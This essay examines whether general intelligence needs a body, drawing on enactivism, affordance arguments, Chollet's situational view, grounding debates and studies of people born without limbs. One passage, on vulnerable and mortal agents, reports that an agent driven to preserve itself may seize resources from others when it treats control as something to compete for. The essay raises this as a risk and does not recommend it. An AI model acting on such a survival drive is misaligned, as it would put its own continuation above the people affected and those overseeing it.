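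They take an example from Goddu and colleagues of a system that has learned from video that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the sequence, but if the light breaks, the system hasn't learned how to stop the traffic or find the fault. The pump and the fan illustrated the same difference between observing and intervening. The example counts against learning from video alone, but much less against a system that has also read repair manuals or can experiment.

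It is also unclear how much of a body enactivism requires. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied, and whether a machine's self-maintenance might mean looking after its battery, hardware or learned skills. If a software agent counts, the chat assistant with web search already has some of what they ask for.

The survival requirement is harder to meet, but it seems to concern where goals come from rather than how well a system pursues them. A student who works on a problem only because her supervisor chose it doesn't reason worse as a result. Motives do affect what people achieve, since she may give up sooner or overlook a more interesting problem. But an engineer can make a program persistent without making it able to die.

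### Cracking a coconut on an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no program running on an ordinary computer can be generally intelligent, even if it controls a robot. Their argument is about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a hard corner for cracking coconuts. The argument has five steps:

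1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories and rules it started with.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that its makers did not build in, at least implicitly.
5. So no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

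Step 1 is reasonable. Step 2 is true, but it doesn't rule out searching. Nobody can list all the prime numbers, yet a short program can check whether any given number is prime. Similarly, to open a coconut, a robot needs to try actions or predict their results, and to recognise an open coconut. It doesn't need a list of everything an engine block is good for.

Step 3 is true only in a narrow sense. Everything a program does follows from its code and its input, but the input need not be known in advance. A robot's camera can record facts that its makers never knew, and a neural network can form categories that nobody gave it. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, which limits what the network can find. That is true, but people make discoveries even though their eyes and brains limit what they can notice.

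They add that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its actions come from the history of its own internal organisation. This describes trained networks poorly, because two networks with the same design but different training each store the results of their own history and can respond differently to the same question.

Step 4 depends on what "implicitly" means. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the coconut trick if it knew three things: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. But a person would probably find it in the same way. People may never find new uses either, if a new use must not follow from anything the finder knew or observed. If a use only has to be one that nobody had thought of, programs already find new ones. For example, Layzell's genetic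 algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as an aerial, a use nobody had listed.

The paper also describes a robot that has to open a coconut with only the engine block. Random movements might reveal that the block is hard, but the robot can't tell that this brings it closer to its goal, so success would be, in the paper's words, "blind luck". That worry is justified for a robot that knows nothing. Suppose it needs the right sequence of ten actions, choosing from 20 at each step. Trying all 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) sequences at one a minute would take nearly 20 million years. If some knowledge of physics reduces the plausible actions to two at each step, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences remain, which take about 17 hours. The difficulty comes from the robot's ignorance, which learning can reduce, and not from its control by an algorithm.

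Roli and colleagues also use mathematics as an example. Andrew Wiles compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to exploring a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they say that such insights are not algorithmic. But Claude, which runs on ordinary computers, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with guidance from Alpöge, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in November 2026. Some of the insight may have been Alpöge's, but in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude far outpaced him near the end. So either such proofs need less non-algorithmic insight than the argument assumes, or an algorithm can have the kind of insight they need.

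The rest of the argument is about having goals of one's own. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger contrasts algorithms with living things, which build and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals. He still defends the contrast, and on Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026) he discussed the ability to judge which problems are relevant. Choosing good problems is an important part of intelligence, but people often do it by asking what others need, and a system could learn a good deal about that from reading. The argument doesn't establish that only something that can die is able to judge relevance.

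### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC series of tests, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is "situational", meaning that a brain works only together with a body, surroundings, other people and their tools. He doubted that a newly made human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon becomes far more intelligent than people.

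He also pointed to children who grow up without human contact and don't develop normal human abilities. He argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, because the surroundings put a hard limit on what it can become.

Yudkowsky answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He accepted that no mind does well in every conceivable environment, but pointed out that the real world is full of regularities. Human brains evolved for life on Earth, yet astronauts could function on the Moon because learning from past experience works there too. The human brain also works much better than other primates' brains across a wide range of environments, including many it did not evolve to handle.

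Children raised in isolation show that a good brain isn't enough, but they don't show that surroundings determine the upper limit of intelligence. Several families have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the chimpanzees learned to talk. Their surroundings were roughly the same as a human child's, so the brain made the difference. Surroundings seem to matter most if we compare only children in good and bad surroundings, while the brain seems to matter most if we compare only species.

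If much of human intelligence is in books and tools, as Chollet says, machines that can read books and use tools can draw on it too. A language model's training gives it a large share of what people have written down, so it doesn't start out like a child in a forest.

Chollet's own later definition of intelligence also weakens the idea of a ceiling. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. A learner in poor surroundings has less experience and will acquire fewer skills, but by this definition it isn't less intelligent if it learns just as efficiently from the experience it has.

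### What counts as a body

Recent papers disagree about whether general intelligence needs a body, partly because they define a body differently:

| Position | What counts as having a body | Does general intelligence need one? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* | Sensing and moving in a physical or virtual environment, much as a person does | Yes |
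| Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond* | A physical, biological or simulated system in a feedback loop with its environment | Probably, though a body may not be enough |
| Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* | Being present in physical space | No, and a simulated body isn't needed either |

A character in a realistic video game could have a body by the first two definitions but not by the third. The main disagreement is about systems that deal only with text, files and websites.

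Tan and Jaiswal argue that even abstract planning depends on physical details. A route through a building is useless if the ceiling is too low or the floor can't bear the robot's weight. They also argue that language leaves too much out. If someone asks whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, any answer ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. That is true, but the example undermines their case, because a machine can rely on what others found out just as the person answering can.

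They also argue that, because no accepted test for AGI exists, most researchers will probably be convinced only by a robot that copes with the real world for a long time. They may be right about researchers, but evidence that would convince people a system is intelligent is different from what makes it intelligent. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl make the more modest claim that embodied AI is the next fundamental step towards AGI.

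Ma and Narayanan, by contrast, argue that intelligence does not require a physical body. They compare five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system satisfies all of them if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs only data. Motivation and learning need some way to tell good states from bad ones, and understanding causes needs an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. These three therefore need grounding, which they argue a digital environment can provide.

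One proposed example is a language model on a server that can browse the web, keep files and write its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money and proves to websites that a human is present, but follows only direct instructions, so all the ideas come from the model.

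The example is good evidence that an agent can plan and learn without a body of its own. Bodies are still involved, though, because the agent deals with a helper and customers who have them.

Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence *requires* grounding is less convincing. They show that four properties together are enough for intelligence, and that three of them need grounding. This makes grounding necessary only if nothing can be intelligent without those three properties. They argue that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but that would rule out only one alternative. They also say that understanding cause and effect requires interaction, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a model trained only to predict text could learn how to run new experiments.

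They deny that intelligence requires a body. A system could in principle learn how objects behave from images and sound, but they accept that a body makes this far more efficient and may be the only practical way. They also expect AI to become intelligent first through embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

### Hunger, heat and a figure made of dots

Some neuroscientists think the important part of having a body is keeping track of its internal state. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal embodiment and distinguishes it from external embodiment, which is interaction with the world. People feel hunger, heat and tiredness, and their bodies keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges. A language model can describe hunger without ever having needed food. The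 same team argued for this view in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026.

Their main example is a point-light display, a picture of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body. People immediately recognise a person, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Some later models recognised the figure, but failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes the difference to people's lifetime of bodily experience.

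The same article says that even newborns can recognise such figures, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation because newborns have hardly any experience of moving. Evolution may have built in the ability instead, in which case a machine could get it from its designers or its training. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix many such failures. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the failures are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

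Their proposed remedy doesn't require a biological body either. They suggest giving models internal variables that change over time and affect their behavior, then testing whether a model will rest or look for "food" in a simulation when these needs conflict with its task. According to UCLA Health, the signals could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that the team sees no need to copy human neurobiology. The team hopes such signals would make models safer, for example by leading them to ask for more information instead of guessing. Whether or not that works, a system on a server could keep a running estimate of its own uncertainty, since that requires only software.

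Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, go further and argue that an agent should be vulnerable and mortal. Damage can change a living thing's senses, limbs and brain, and some damage is permanent. A vulnerable, mortal agent has a reason to keep its options open. They measure those options with empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. A dead agent has an empowerment of zero because it can no longer affect anything. They expect that an agent trying to preserve its options over a long period will learn how the world works in general and care for others on whom its future depends.

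A need to survive could plausibly encourage general learning, but it could also encourage an agent to take resources from others. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may do this when they see control as something to compete for. They outline how to study the question with reinforcement learning, where vulnerability and death are features of a program. A simulation could therefore supply the proposed conditions, at least in part.

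### People born without arms

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they answer the objection that AI has no body. They write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, although he dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

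Readers on Daily Nous raised good objections. One pointed out that Hawking had a body, and that many people who think intelligence requires embodiment mean only that it requires feedback from an environment. Another noted that the paper defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, so an interest in human abilities can hardly be dismissed as bias.

Hawking is also a poor test because his illness began when he was about 21. By then he had walked, written and handled objects for two decades. People who never had a particular bodily ability are better evidence.

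According to motor simulation theories, people understand an action by imitating it in the parts of the brain that control movement. Someone who has never had arms can't do this for arm movements. In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions about as well as others did.

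The later paper *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* confirms that people born without arms recognise mimed hand actions normally. But they did worse with arm movements when the display was degraded to moving dots. Having the relevant limb therefore seems to help when the picture is poor, although recognising the action doesn't depend on it.

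Studies of hands support the same conclusion. In a standard test, people see a picture of a rotated hand and judge whether it is a left or right hand. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, they take longer when their own hand would be hard to put in that position, which suggests that they imagine moving it. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* that people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later, so experience of having both hands apparently helps with this task.

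Losing the use of a limb can also affect some abilities more than others. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as other people did, although earlier work had found such patients less sensitive to human movement in point-light displays.

*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes people with facial paralysis from birth, some of whom recognised other people's expressions efficiently. They may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate, but they still show that a brain can recognise expressions without imitating them.

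A missing limb should matter most in tasks like these, which concern bodies, yet most of the effects are small or appear only under difficult conditions. None of the studies suggests a loss of general intelligence. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles from an early age, never learn to walk, but their intelligence is generally normal. Together with the evidence on what blind people know about how things look, this makes it hard to name any one sense or limb that intelligence needs.

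But all of these people still have bodies. Someone without arms may write and eat with her feet, and even a child who can barely move can look around, feel touch and get an adult to fetch things. Nobody has ever grown up without a body, so studies of people can show that a mind doesn't need particular body parts, but not that it could do without all of them.

### A single family of examples

Fellous and colleagues suggest that intelligence may need a body because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, from octopuses to people, have bodies. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that "actual" general intelligence may depend on having a body.

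The weakness of this argument is that known intelligent animals have much else in common. They all consist of cells, contain a lot of water and descend from the same early life, yet few people think that intelligence requires water. They may share a feature because intelligence needs it, or because evolution had no other way to make an animal. Evolution would never have produced a brain that didn't control a body, even if it could think, because it wouldn't have helped an animal survive or reproduce.

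Bakshi describes human intelligence as a sample of one, and proposes to keep only those requirements that any general intelligence would have, discarding those that people merely happen to meet. The difficulty is knowing which are which. One approach is to ask what a body does for a person and whether anything else could do the same job:

| What a body gives a person | What else might provide it |
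|---|---|
| Observations of the physical world | Other people's reports, pictures and recordings |
| A way to test ideas about causes | Reports of experiments, software tools, simulations or a helper |
| Reasons to care how things turn out | Goals that a designer or user sets |
| Signals about its own condition | Software that tracks uncertainty or remaining resources |
| Fast control of movement | Nothing without an actuator and quick feedback |

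The substitutes are sometimes worse. A written report won't contain the answer to a question its author didn't think of, and a designer can set a goal badly. But only the physical skill in the last row inherently requires a body, and many definitions of general intelligence leave that skill out.

Language models can't completely settle whether intelligence requires a body, because they learned so much from text written by people with bodies. A cleaner test would be a system that developed in an artificial world, with no human text and nothing resembling a body, and then learned to solve many unfamiliar kinds of problem. AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way, but it had to be trained separately for each game.
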